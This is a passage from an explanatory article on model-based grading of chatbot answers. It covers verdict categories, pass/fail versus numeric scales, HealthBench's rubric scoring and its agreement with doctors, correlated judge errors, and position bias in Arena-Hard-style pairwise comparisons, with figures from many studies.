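Answer B: "Not necessarily. A half-full freezer keeps food frozen for about 24 hours, so after 30 hours some of yours has probably started to thaw, and you'll need to check each item. You can refreeze anything that still has ice crystals in it. You should throw out meat, fish and cooked food that has thawed and no longer feels as cold as it would in a fridge. Tasting food is not a safe way to check it."

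Both answers are accurate, clear and about the same length, and a judge using a scale from 1 to 10 could easily give each of them an 8. Now suppose the judge has a reference with three necessary points (refreeze food with ice crystals, throw out perishable food that has become warm, don't taste it) and the following verdicts:

| Verdict | Definition | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Contains a false claim that could change what the user does | Finds the cause before release |
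| Unable to judge | Makes a claim that could change what the user does, and the judge can't tell whether it is true | Sends the answer to an expert |
| Incomplete | Leaves out at least one necessary point | Adds the missing point to the chatbot's instructions |
| Great | Uses every detail in the question that affects the advice, and gives only instructions that the user can carry out | Saves the answer as an example for later versions |
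| Good | Anything else | Nothing |

The judge goes down the list and stops at the first verdict that applies, so no answer can get two. Four rules cover the likely borderline cases:

- A refusal, or a reply that only asks a question, is incomplete.
- A false claim that wouldn't affect what the user does, such as a wrong date for the invention of the freezer, doesn't make an answer wrong, but it can't be great.
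- Repeating a detail isn't the same as using it. To return "great", the judge must quote the sentence in which each detail changes the advice.
- Length doesn't count either way.

Answer A contains no false claim and covers all three points. But it gives a range for freezers in general, although the user said this one was half full. The answer also depends on how long the food has been above 4 °C, which the user can't know because nobody measured it. The verdict is "good".

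Answer B uses both details in its second sentence to conclude that thawing has probably started. It also replaces the two-hour rule with a test that the user can do by hand. The verdict is "great", and the judge can quote the sentences that justify it. If B also claimed that thawed chicken is safe as long as it smells normal, the verdict would fall to "wrong", even with nearly all of the text unchanged. On a numeric scale, the same mistake might lower the score by only a point or two.

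This list treats a great answer as one that fits the user's situation. A developer who cares more about warmth or brevity would need different definitions. Before using the list, a developer should have two people label the same 50 or so answers. If they often disagree about which details affect the advice, the definition of "great" needs more work.

### Sixty judges on 600 hard answers

Vaugrante and Hagendorff also tested true-or-false verdicts. They had Gemini 3.1 Pro answer 600 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions. The judges saw each question, Gemini's answer and a verified reference. The researchers created 60 judge designs by combining ten models with three prompt lengths and two levels of reasoning effort.

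On average the judges were right 96.5% of the time, and individual designs ranged from 92.7% to 98.3%. A lower reasoning effort made almost no difference (96.4% against 96.5%).

Those figures depend partly on how the researchers decided which verdicts were right. When at least 90% of the 60 judge designs agreed on an answer, the majority verdict became the correct label. This settled 553 of the 600 answers, including 429 on which all the designs agreed and were therefore all counted as right. People labelled the other 47. Under these rules, the average accuracy would have been at least 90% even if every judge had been wrong about all 47. The judges were right about those 47 answers 64.4% of the time. These were the most disputed answers, so the judges' true overall accuracy is probably much higher than that, but the study can't establish that it is 96.5%.

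The length of the prompt changed the kind of mistake more than the number. Vaugrante and Hagendorff define leniency as the share of a judge's errors in which it accepted a wrong answer. It fell from 81.3% with the shortest prompt to 52.4% with the longest. Multiplying these shares by the number of errors shows how the mix changed, out of 12,000 verdicts for each prompt:

| Prompt | Accuracy | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected | All errors |
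|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 96.6% | 330 | 76 | 406 |
| With four examples | 96.8% | 283 | 103 | 386 |
| Longest, with 14 examples | 96.0% | 249 | 226 | 475 |

With the longest prompt, the judges accepted a quarter fewer wrong answers but rejected three times as many right ones, so the fall in leniency doesn't mean that they judged better. Some of those rejections may follow from the prompt itself, which counts a response as false if its reasoning contains a serious error, even when the final answer is right. A judge that followed this rule could disagree with a majority whose prompts didn't include it.

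The best prompt depends on how the verdicts will be used. With the shortest prompt, the judges accepted wrong answers 254 more times than they rejected right ones, so they overstated Gemini's success rate by about 2.1 percentage points. With the longest prompt, the two kinds of error nearly cancelled out, and the overstatement was 0.2 points. A developer who wants an overall success rate might therefore prefer the longest prompt. The prompt with four examples produced the fewest errors, so it might suit a developer who acts on each verdict separately.

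The choice of model mattered even more. Gemini 3.7 Flash and GPT-5.6 Terra had similar accuracy (94.1% and 95.6%), but 97.2% of Gemini's errors were lenient, compared with 41.1% of GPT's. Gemini's verdicts would have overstated the success rate by about 5.6 points, while GPT's would have understated it by about 0.8. Vaugrante and Hagendorff recommend checking the direction of a judge's errors as well as its accuracy, and combining verdicts from two or three models.

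### The case for pass or fail

Some practitioners think even three verdicts are too many. *Why do you recommend binary (pass/fail) evaluations instead of 1-5 ratings* (hamel.dev, 2025), part of a guide for engineers building products with language models, recommends starting with pass or fail. It argues that people disagree about the difference between a 3 and a 4, and often choose a middle score to avoid a hard decision. It says that having only two options makes them decide and reduces the time they spend debating each answer.

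The article's other argument, that ratings need larger samples to detect a difference, is weaker. It can be true if the ratings are very noisy, but reducing a reliable score to pass or fail loses information. If scores follow a bell curve and the pass mark is in the middle, a developer needs about 57% more answers to detect the same small improvement with pass or fail grades than with the scores themselves.

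That loss of information is also the main objection to pass-or-fail verdicts, which can hide an improvement even more easily than three labels can. Pakzad recommends categories for sorting and routing but prefers numbers for qualities that vary by degree, such as helpfulness and completeness.

hamel.dev replies that a developer can split the quality into several pass-or-fail checks. Instead of rating factual accuracy from 1 to 5, the judge checks whether the answer contains each of five expected facts, and the developer reports that it has four of them. The result still shows gradual progress, and it also shows which fact is missing.

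The reply works only if someone can write the right checks in advance. Answers A and B would both score three out of three on the necessary points about frozen food, so the developer would need further checks to tell them apart, such as whether the answer takes account of the half-full freezer. The developer would also have to write new checks for every question. HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations, takes this approach on a large scale.

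## HealthBench: replacing one score with many yes-or-no criteria

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, tests how well chatbots answer health questions. It consists of 5,000 conversations, each with a list of what doctors think a good reply should or shouldn't contain. A model judge decides whether the reply meets each criterion, and a program adds up the points. Each verdict is yes or no, but the total can still distinguish a good answer from a better one.

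HealthBench has 48,562 criteria from 262 doctors, with a median of 11 per conversation. The doctors wrote most of these for one specific conversation each. Another 34, called consensus criteria, apply to many conversations. One example is whether the reply directs a person with an emergency to emergency care. Criteria that describe bad content have negative points, and they are common. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) graded 3,474 of Google's AI-written search summaries with HealthBench's criteria, and 30% of the criteria described something to avoid.

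The judge, GPT-4.1, receives a separate request for each criterion and explains its verdict before giving it.

### Turning the verdicts into a score

OpenAI's rule, which HTN's *OpenAI introduces HealthBench benchmark for evaluating capabilities of health AI systems* (2025) quotes, compares the points a reply earned with the most it could have earned. If criterion i is worth p(i) points, and m(i) is 1 when the reply meets it and 0 when it doesn't, then

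score = Σ p(i) · m(i) / Σ (positive p(i) only).

The bottom of the fraction leaves out the negative points because a perfect reply meets every positive criterion and no negative one. A very bad reply can score below zero. A model's result on the benchmark is its average score over all the conversations.

The two replies about the half-full freezer show how the formula separates acceptable answers. Answer A ignored the half-full freezer and gave a two-hour rule that the user couldn't apply. Suppose the developer writes five criteria, with points invented for this example:

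| Criterion | Points | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says that food with ice crystals is safe to refreeze | +5 | Met | Met |
| Tells the user to throw out perishable food that has become warm | +8 | Met | Met |
| Warns against tasting food to check it | +4 | Met | Met |
| Uses the half-full freezer to estimate how long food stays frozen | +3 | Not met | Met |
| Gives a test that depends on something the user can't know | −4 | Met | Not met |

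Answer A scores (5 + 8 + 4 − 4)/20 = 65%, and answer B scores 20/20 = 100%. The list also shows the developer where A lost its points.

Because each criterion is judged separately, anyone can recalculate the score with some criteria removed. *Does the Citation Matter?* removed the criteria about seeking medical care from both the points earned and the points available, to see how the summaries scored on the rest.

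### Choosing the criteria and the points

Now suppose answer B also claims that thawed chicken is safe as long as it smells normal. None of the five criteria mentions smell, so it still scores 100%. A list of criteria can only catch mistakes its writer thought of. *When Rubrics Fail* (2026) examined this weakness by having DeepSeek-v3.2 insert errors into HealthBench answers from OpenAI's o3, and found that medical rubrics can miss made-up claims.

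The developer could add a criterion worth −8 points for the claim about smell, which would lower the dangerous reply's score to 60%, just below answer A's. If the criterion were worth −6, the reply would score 70% and beat answer A. Under a points system, thorough advice elsewhere in a reply can offset dangerous advice, which the verdict "wrong" in the earlier list did not allow. If one mistake makes a reply unusable, the developer should fail the reply outright rather than just deduct points.

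The formula doesn't determine whether −6 or −8 is right. *GAPS* (2025), a rival medical benchmark, criticises HealthBench because its doctors chose the criteria and points without explaining why they ranked one above another. GAPS instead uses a program to write criteria from published medical guidelines. This makes the reasons easier to trace, but guidelines don't cover everything that matters in a reply, such as whether a frightened user can follow it.

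Vague criteria bring back the problem with numeric scores. If the list included "explains the advice clearly" for 3 points, the judge would have to decide how clear an explanation must be to earn them, much as it had to decide between a 7 and an 8.

Rewriting such criteria can make judges agree more with each other without making them agree more with people. In *Agreement Without Alignment*, Han and Kim (2026) identified the criteria on which five judges disagreed most and had Claude Opus 5.5 rewrite them without seeing any human labels. For news summaries, agreement among the judges rose by 0.069 on Krippendorff's alpha, but their agreement with experts didn't detectably change. On HealthBench, neither kind of agreement improved. A developer who wants a criterion to match people's judgment probably has to look at cases that people have labelled.

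### How the judge compares with doctors

OpenAI tested the judge against verdicts from 186 of the doctors. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) describes the data as 29,511 cases, each with a conversation, a reply and one of the 34 consensus criteria. In each case, two to five doctors decided whether the reply met the criterion, giving 60,896 verdicts in total.

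The doctors answered "met" 77.0% of the time, so a judge that always said "met" would agree with them on 77% of verdicts. OpenAI instead used macro F1, which gives the two verdicts equal weight. For either verdict,

F1 = 2a/(2a + b + c),

where a counts the cases in which judge and doctor both give that verdict, b those in which only the judge gives it, and c those in which only the doctor does. Macro F1 is the average of the F1 for "met" and the F1 for "not met". The judge that always says "met" gets 0.87 and 0, for a macro F1 of about 0.44.

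GPT-4.1 reached 0.709. *MeditronFO* (2026), a paper on medical language models, calculated the same measure for the doctors by comparing each one with the others on the same case, and got 0.672. Google's Gemma-4-31B scored 0.698.

These figures don't prove that the judges are better than doctors because, as on MT-Bench, a judge always matches one of them when two people disagree. Doctors disagreed on 22.5% of the cases. If exactly two doctors had judged each case, they would have agreed with each other 77.5% of the time, and a judge could equal that rate while being wrong on one in seven of the cases where both doctors agreed.

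Smaller comparisons have been less favourable to the judges. *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese version of the benchmark, also checked English-language judges on 412 of the original cases. The judges scored between 0.667 and 0.674, and the doctors 0.728. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* compared each doctor with the majority of the others on 50 cases with at least three doctors. The doctors matched that majority 87.3% of the time and the judges between 73.0% and 91.3%, but 50 cases are too few to rank them.

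The judge's prompt also affects the score. Han and Kim gave HealthBench's official grading prompt to five newer judges, whose majority vote scored 0.619 against the majority of doctors. With the benchmark's annotation guideline as the rubric, the same judges scored about 0.06 higher.

OpenAI's test also covers only the consensus criteria. In *Does the Citation Matter?*, 85% of the criteria were each specific to one conversation, so a judge could do well on the test and still misjudge most of the criteria that determine a score. This is a concern because, in *MeditronFO*, Gemma was more lenient than GPT-4.1 on the conversation-specific criteria but stricter on the consensus criteria.

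Vague wording explains little of the disagreement among doctors. Borgohain and Mariathas found that doctors disagreed more on criteria that called for a value judgment, but this and the lengths of the criterion and the reply together explained about 1% of the variation. Individual doctors' strictness also mattered little. Missing information in the conversation, such as a user asking about a dose without naming the drug, multiplied the odds of disagreement by 2.55 but explained only about 3% of the variation. Real medical uncertainty had no effect, and most of the disagreement was specific to the case.

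### HealthBench scores since 2025

In a 2025 chart of seven models, OpenAI reported HealthBench scores of 32.0% for GPT-4o, 57.6% for its open model gpt-oss-120b and 59.8% for o3, the highest of the seven. On HealthBench Hard, a harder selection of conversations, these models scored 0.0%, 30.0% and 31.6%. All seven scored between 82.6% and 92.8% when only the consensus criteria counted, so most of the differences came from the more specific criteria.

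Those models are now well behind the best ones. There is also a newer test, HealthBench Professional, which uses GPT-5.4 as its judge.

Changing the judge makes old and new scores hard to compare. *MeditronFO* found that no single correction could convert Gemma's scores into GPT-4.1's, because the two judges differed in opposite directions on the two kinds of criteria. It therefore compared models only when the same judge had graded them.

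### Does splitting a grade improve agreement?

Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test in *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B graded school essays and chatbot answers, giving either one overall grade or a separate grade for each criterion. The essay criteria were traits such as organisation and word choice, while the criteria for chatbot answers were yes-or-no questions about each part of the user's instructions.

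The table shows GPT-4o's agreement with people, measured by Kendall's tau, a rank correlation. For the essays, the last two columns are averages over the traits:

| Material | One overall grade | Criteria in separate requests | All criteria in one request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot answers | 0.536 | 0.464 | 0.167 |
| Essays, first task | 0.437 | 0.449 | 0.439 |
| Essays, second task | 0.695 | 0.658 | 0.655 |
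| Essays, third task | 0.629 | 0.575 | 0.582 |

Splitting the grade slightly raised agreement on the first essay task, which had the most complicated rubric for the overall grade, and lowered it on the rest. Llama's agreement fell in all four cases, even with separate requests. The comparison is imperfect because the judge's overall grades were checked against people's overall grades, and its separate grades against people's separate grades. For the essays, those two sets of human grades came from different raters and partly covered different qualities.

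Adding three scored examples and some context helped GPT-4o more than splitting did. On the first essay task, its average agreement on the traits rose from 0.449 to 0.535.

Huynh and colleagues suggest that the chatbot answers did worse because their method counted every yes-or-no question equally, when some matter more to overall quality. The human grades support this, since the same experts' overall scores and shares of "yes" answers had a correlation of only 0.53 to 0.55. An expert may give a low overall score to an answer that follows four of five instructions, and so gets 80% on the list, if the fifth was the whole point of the request.

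Asking all the questions in one request did the most damage, because the judge then tended to answer "yes" to everything. Newer models seem to handle this better. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* graded nine sets of material with three judges from 2026, asking the questions both together and in separate requests. Only four of the 27 comparisons showed a clear change in accuracy, two in each direction. For two of the judges, separate requests cost about 1.8 times as much in total, although there were nearly five times as many of them.

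Other studies tested parts of the question:

- *ResearchRubrics* (2025) had judges grade AI-written research reports on 2,593 criteria. Macro F1 with people was 0.72 to 0.76 for yes-or-no verdicts and 0.53 to 0.57 when a third level allowed partial credit. The paper concludes that partial credit only adds ambiguity, but macro F1, like exact agreement, tends to fall when there are more labels (from 0.50 to 0.33 for random guessing between equally common verdicts).
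- *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026) replaced one human rater with a model when scoring students' written answers. Agreement within the group of raters didn't fall on 91 of the 103 criteria. This used the best model for each task, and a developer who hasn't checked several models against people wouldn't know which one that is.
- Han and Kim presented a rubric for news summaries as a list of smaller criteria but still asked for one score. Agreement among the judges fell slightly, from 0.577 to 0.556.

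There is therefore only weak evidence that splitting a grade into criteria makes a judge agree better with people, and the result seems to depend on the method for combining the criteria into a total.

### Judges and human raters on essay traits

Splitting a grade also doesn't stop a judge from being too harsh. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch had five judges grade 258 essays by English learners on six traits, from 1 to 5, and compared the results with two trained raters' scores. Three judges were ordinary language models. The other two, Jev and Perplexity's Decider, were decision models, which return a probability for each permitted answer and write no text.

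| Judge | Average gap from the rounded human score | Average gap from the exact human average | Exact agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | −1.28 | −1.04 | 14.1% |
| Jev | −1.25 | −1.01 | 13.4% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | −1.16 | −0.93 | 15.0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | −0.77 | −0.54 | 29.8% |
| Decider | −0.46 | −0.23 | 47.1% |

Every judge gave the essays lower scores than the human raters did, three of them by about a full level. Part of the gap in the first column comes from rounding, because the two raters' average fell halfway between levels in nearly half of the cases and the researchers rounded these up. The two raters gave the same score 51.4% of the time.

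The judges were better at ranking the essays than their exact agreement suggests. Raising all of Jev's scores by one level would have increased its exact agreement from 13.4% to 50.4%. A developer could find and correct an error like this with human scores for a sample of essays, but wouldn't know about it from the written criteria alone.

The gap varied by trait. Luna's scores were 0.52 of a level too low on cohesion and 1.95 levels too low on grammar. The top level for grammar refers to native-like writing, which the judges may have applied more literally than the raters did. Rao and Callison-Burch suspect that the raters followed conventions missing from the written criteria, but they couldn't rule out other causes, such as a general tendency to avoid top scores.

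### When mistakes don't cancel out

A long list of criteria should make a score more reliable, because mistakes in opposite directions cancel out. Suppose a list has 11 equally weighted criteria, and the judge gets each one wrong 20% of the time, equally often in either direction. If the mistakes are independent, the typical error in the score is √(0.2/11), or about 13 percentage points.

But one misunderstanding can affect several verdicts. A judge that misreads a dose may wrongly fail a reply on accuracy, safety and following guidelines. If the mistakes on any two criteria have a correlation of 0.3, the typical error is √(1 + 10 × 0.3) = 2 times as large as it would be if the mistakes were independent, or 27 points. Two criteria that reward nearly the same thing increase this error and count that thing twice.

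Averaging over thousands of conversations reduces random errors like these, but it doesn't correct a judge that is consistently strict or lenient. On a sample of HealthBench verdicts, Luna marked criteria as met 13.8 percentage points less often than the doctors. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), three judges agreed with 89% to 98% of the human verdicts that a criterion was not met, but with only 22% to 49% of the verdicts that one was met. Their strictness probably came from how they treated partly met criteria. A judge may also grade its own answers more leniently on individual criteria, and GPT-4.1 grades other OpenAI models on HealthBench.

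Adding judges from other companies helps less than one might expect. Rao and Callison-Burch looked at the mistakes about which Jev was most confident, on criteria with several levels, and found that the three language models had given the same wrong answer 96.0% of the time. The figure would have been about 50% if their mistakes had been independent of Jev's. With a more expensive model from each company, it was still 94.8%.

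## Arena-Hard: comparing two answers and the effect of their order

Arena-Hard is a benchmark in which a model judge compares each chatbot's answers with those of one fixed model. This method doesn't need criteria for every prompt, like those doctors wrote for HealthBench, and the judge can detect differences too small to change a score. But judges often favour an answer because it comes first or second in the judge's prompt, and this position bias is strongest when the two answers are close in quality.

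In *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024) chose the 500 prompts from 200,000 that people had typed into Chatbot Arena. They grouped the prompts by topic, then had GPT-4-Turbo count how many of seven qualities each prompt had, such as asking for something specific or requiring specialist knowledge. "Yo, what up my brother" had none, and a request for a program that counts the faces in each frame of a video had all seven. They took two prompts from each of 250 high-scoring topics.

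### From five verdicts to a win rate

The fixed model, or baseline, is an early version of GPT-4, and the judge is GPT-4-Turbo. The judge first writes its own answer to the prompt. It then looks for mistakes in the other two, considers whether they are helpful, relevant, concise and, where it matters, creative, and checks for missing information. Finally, it picks one of five verdicts:

| Verdict | Points for A | Points for B |
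|---|---|---|
| A is significantly better | 1 | 0 |
| A is slightly better | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Tie | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B is slightly better | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| B is significantly better | 0 | 1 |

The points are one simple way to combine the verdicts. *Arena-Hard-Auto*, Stanford AIMS Lab's table of results for 72 models, seems to use them, since its scores run from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.125, as the average of two such verdicts would. For example, if the judge calls the tested model's answer significantly better when it comes first (1 point) and calls a tie when the order is reversed (0.5 points), the score for that prompt is 0.75. Judging 500 prompts in both orders takes 1,000 judgments per model and costs about $20.

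Li and colleagues calculate a win rate instead. They use the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each chatbot a strength β and sets the probability that chatbot i beats chatbot j at

P(i beats j) = 1/(1 + exp(β(j) − β(i))).

A program finds the model strengths that best fit the verdicts, counting a heavy loss more than a narrow one. A model's win rate is its probability of beating the baseline, so the baseline gets 50%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's win rate was 79.3%, with a 95% confidence interval from 77.2% to 81.3%.

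Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 0.666 on the Stanford table, lower than its win rate, probably because a slight win earns 0.75 there but counts as a full win in a win rate. GPT-4o is just behind Claude 3.5 Sonnet by win rate (79.2%) but just ahead of it on the Stanford table (0.668), so the way verdicts are added up can change the order of closely ranked models.

### Why comparison can separate similar answers

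The two replies about the half-full freezer could both get an 8 from a judge that sees them separately. A judge that sees them together can see that only answer B used the fact that the freezer was half full. It only has to decide whether that detail makes B better, not whether it is worth a 9. Suppose one chatbot often has a small advantage like this and wins 60% of 500 comparisons. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 56% to 64%, so its lead is clear, even if separate grading would have given both chatbots all 8s.

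Arena-Hard separates 87.4% of model pairs, compared with 22.6% for MT-Bench, but it also has more prompts and harder ones. To test the effect of choosing hard prompts, Li and colleagues ran the comparison on two random sets of 500 Chatbot Arena prompts. These separated 74.7% and 76.3% of model pairs, compared with 80.5% for the chosen prompts in the same test, so the choice of prompts explains little of the gap. The number of prompts explains some of it, because more prompts give narrower confidence intervals. Comparing two answers probably explains part of the rest, but Li and colleagues never tested a change of format alone.

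### Two ways to measure position bias

A developer can measure position bias by showing a judge each pair of answers in both orders. One measure is the share of all verdicts that go to the first answer, which should be 50%. The other is the flip rate, the share of pairs for which the judge picks a different answer after the swap, which should be 0%. Here are three imaginary judges, each with ten pairs (20 verdicts) and no ties:

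| Judge | Same answer wins in both orders | First position wins both times | Second position wins both times | Verdicts for first position | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 pairs | 2 pairs | 2 pairs | 10 of 20 (50%) | 40% |
| 2 | 6 pairs | 4 pairs | 0 pairs | 14 of 20 (70%) | 40% |
| 3 | 9 pairs | 1 pair | 0 pairs | 11 of 20 (55%) | 10% |

An answer that wins in both orders wins once from each position, so it adds one verdict to each. Judge 1 looks perfectly fair by the first measure but contradicts itself on four pairs in ten, because its flips in the two directions cancel out. Judge 2 flips just as often, but always in favour of the first position. If the first position wins both times in F of N pairs and the second position in S of them, then

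share for first position = 1/2 + (F − S)/(2N)

flip rate = (F + S)/N.

Some real judges resemble judge 1. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) had four judges compare summaries of 200 Guardian science articles. The summaries were all about the same length relative to their articles. In one version of the test, gpt-oss-120b gave 49.5% of its verdicts to the first summary but flipped on 23.7% of the pairs. Other judges strongly favor one position. In *BayesJudge* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 chose whichever news summary came second in both orders 794 times, and whichever came first in both orders only once.

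A measure in which opposite preferences cancel out can understate a judge's position bias. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) gave five judges 50 pairs of identical answers and subtracted the share of verdicts for the second answer from the share for the first. The difference was no more than 0.04 for any judge, and Soumik calls position bias negligible. But a judge can easily see that two identical answers are a tie, so the test is weak evidence of how it would compare different answers of similar quality. Norman and colleagues, using their own measure, found a position bias of 0.125 for one of the five judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash. The judges in their study ranged from 0.002 to 0.192.

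In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), the first answer won on 21 of 29 questions with GPT-4o-mini as judge and on 17 of 29 with GPT-4.1-mini. A difference of four questions in a sample this small could easily be chance, so it is weak evidence for the paper's claim that position bias depends on the judge.

### When the order decided the winner

In 2023, the order alone could reverse which of two models won. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators*, tested the prompt behind the first Vicuna results, in which the judge scores two answers side by side from 1 to 10. The prompt told the judge not to let the order affect its judgment. The researchers compared Vicuna-13B with two other models on 80 questions:

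| Judge | Vicuna's opponent | Vicuna's wins when first | Vicuna's wins when second | Results that changed with the order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | ChatGPT | 51.3% | 23.8% | 46.3% |
| GPT-4 | Alpaca-13B | 92.5% | 92.5% | 5.0% |
| ChatGPT | ChatGPT | 2.5% | 82.5% | 82.5% |
| ChatGPT | Alpaca-13B | 37.5% | 90.0% | 52.5% |

With ChatGPT as the judge, Vicuna beat ChatGPT on 2 of the 80 questions when its answers came first and on 66 when they came second. A test that used only one order could therefore have made either model look like the clear winner. GPT-4 tended to prefer the first answer instead. Its verdicts changed with the order much less often when Vicuna faced Alpaca, a weaker model, and most often when it gave the two answers scores no more than a point apart.

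### Fifteen judges and three measures

Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Judging the Judges* (the same main title as Soumik's paper), ran a much larger test, with 15 judges and more than 150,000 evaluations. The judges compared answers from about 40 models on 22 tasks from MT-Bench and DevBench, a benchmark of software development. The study used three measures:

- Repetition stability is how often a judge gives its most common verdict when it sees exactly the same prompt several times.
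- Position consistency is the share of pairs with the same result in both orders, or 1 minus the flip rate.
- Preference fairness runs from −1, when the first position always wins, to 1, when the second always wins. A judge with no overall preference scores 0.

The formula for preference fairness multiplies the number of flips in each direction by that direction's share of all flips. It looks complicated but simplifies to a subtraction:

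S × S/(F + S) − F × F/(F + S) = S − F.

The researchers then rescale the result to run from −1 to 1, so it carries the same information as the share of verdicts for the first position. These are the results for five of the judges:

| Judge | Repetition stability, MT-Bench | Position consistency, MT-Bench | Preference fairness, MT-Bench | Position consistency, DevBench | Preference fairness, DevBench |
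|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.97 | 0.82 | 0.02 | 0.83 | −0.13 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.96 | 0.82 | 0.01 | 0.76 | 0.22 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.96 | 0.80 | −0.05 | 0.89 | −0.03 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.97 | 0.62 | 0.23 | 0.84 | 0.03 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.89 | 0.57 | 0.18 | 0.23 | 0.75 |

Random variation can't explain most of these flips. A judge as repeatable as GPT-4 would change its verdict between two identical runs on about 6% of pairs, but GPT-4 changed its verdict on 18% when the answers were swapped. A judge can be very repeatable and still very biased: in Norman and colleagues' tests, Qwen 3 8B repeated its verdicts 99.2% of the time but had a position bias of 0.192, the highest they reported.

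The bias also depended on the task. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had almost no overall preference for either position on MT-Bench but tended to favour the second answer on DevBench, so developers have to measure a judge's bias on the material it will grade. When judges chose among three answers instead of two, GPT-3.5's consistency fell from 0.70 to 0.34 and GPT-4o's from 0.76 to 0.68, partly because a judge had to make the same choice in three orders, rather than two, to count as consistent.

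Shi and colleagues found that judges were least consistent when the answers were close in quality, but their measure of quality exaggerates this effect. They defined the quality gap as the distance of a model's win rate from 50%, counting each flip as half a win. A judge that flipped on every pair would show a gap of zero, however different the answers were, and one that flipped on 40% of pairs could show a gap of at most 30 points. The finding is probably still right, because Wang and colleagues' comparison with Alpaca and MT-Bench's swap test both support it and don't have this problem. Answer length made very little difference to consistency.

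### Possible causes

Zarei and colleagues tested one cause by moving the article that the judges used to check the summaries. When the article came first, next to the first summary, most judges' flips favoured the first summary. When it came last, next to the second summary, they favoured the second. The summary next to the article had the advantage in seven of the eight combinations of judge and layout. DeepSeek-V3.1 changed the most. With the article first, it chose whichever summary came first in 52.3% of pairs and whichever came second in 1.0%. With the article last, the figures were 7.2% and 25.5%. Labels can also have an effect. Zheng and colleagues found that Claude-v1 favoured "Assistant A".

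The design of language models also lets the order of the answers affect a verdict. In a standard model, each token can draw only on the text before it, so the first answer can influence how the model processes the second, but the second can't influence how it processes the first. The model also encodes each token's position. Researchers have changed both mechanisms in open models so that the order of the answers no longer matters. These mechanisms explain how order can affect a verdict, but not why one judge prefers the first answer and another the second.

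Judges may also choose by position when they can't distinguish the answers by quality, though nobody has tested this directly. Zarei and colleagues favour this explanation, but the pairs on which their judges flipped were hardly more alike than the others (average text similarity 0.876 against 0.868). The explanation could still be right, because two summaries can have nearly the same wording and still differ in one important fact.

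Smaller models seem more affected by the order of the answers, and reasoning seems to help. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026), which covers more than judging, found strong effects in models with fewer than 32 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) and almost none in models that reason at length before answering. But gpt-oss-120b reasoned before its verdicts in the Guardian test and still flipped on about a quarter of the pairs. Some of those flips were probably random, since its verdicts also varied between identical runs. Asking an ordinary model to write out its reasoning may not help. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) found fewer extreme differences between the two orders when judges gave their verdicts without writing out their reasoning.

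### Judging in both orders

The usual remedy, from MT-Bench, is to judge each pair of answers in both orders and call it a tie if the verdicts disagree. This removes the average advantage of position because each answer comes first once. But a judge that always picked the first answer would then give every model a win rate of 50%, which is fair but doesn't show which model is better.

An unstable judge can also produce the same win rate as a stable one. Suppose two judges compare models X and Y on 100 prompts, seeing each pair of answers in both orders. One never flips and picks X 65 times and Y 35 times. The other picks X in both orders 40 times and Y 10 times, and flips on the remaining 50. If each flip counts as a tie, worth half a win, X's win rate is 65% with either judge. A developer should therefore report the flip rate as well, since it can be high. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing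 LLM-as-a-Judge?* found that, for three small or inexpensive judges, the share of verdicts that failed to reverse properly after a swap ranged from 25.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to 76.2% for Llama 3 8B.

Arena-Hard's five verdicts keep more information than a simple tie would. If the judge calls the tested model's answer significantly better when it comes first but slightly worse when it comes second, the model scores 1 and 0.25 points. It averages 0.625, so it still gets some credit for the stronger preference.

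Judging each pair in both orders doubles the number of judgments, which may be unnecessary if the developer only wants to rank models. If the baseline's answer always comes first, every tested model has roughly the same advantage or disadvantage. Li and colleagues ran Arena-Hard this way with one judgment per prompt, and its ranking of 20 models had a correlation of 0.947 with people's ranking on Chatbot Arena, compared with 0.932 for judging in both orders. The win rates could still be too high or too low. Judging each pair once in a random order avoids that problem over many prompts, but it can't show which verdicts would have changed if the order were reversed.

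Only modest evidence suggests that swapping the order of the answers makes verdicts more accurate. Wang and colleagues compared GPT-4's verdicts on the 80 questions with the majority view of three people. With the original prompt, GPT-4 agreed with the majority on 52.7% of questions. Agreement rose to 60.9% when GPT-4 explained its scores before giving them and the researchers averaged six runs. Swapping the answers in three of those runs raised agreement to 62.5%, a gain of about one question. For ChatGPT, swapping added 3.1 percentage points.

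In Soumik's test on 400 MT-Bench comparisons, swapping the order of the answers raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's agreement with people by 4.7 points, but the other four judges showed no clear gain from swapping alone. Some of Gemini's gain may have come from ties, because the swapping rule produces more of them and people also voted for ties.

Letting the judge declare a tie doesn't reliably reduce the effect of order. When Zarei and colleagues added the option "Equal", disagreement between the two orders rose in six of eight settings. With the article first, DeepSeek-V3.1 chose "Equal" for only one of 1,200 pairs, yet its disagreement rose from 53.2% to 69.8%, so the presence of the option changed its other choices.

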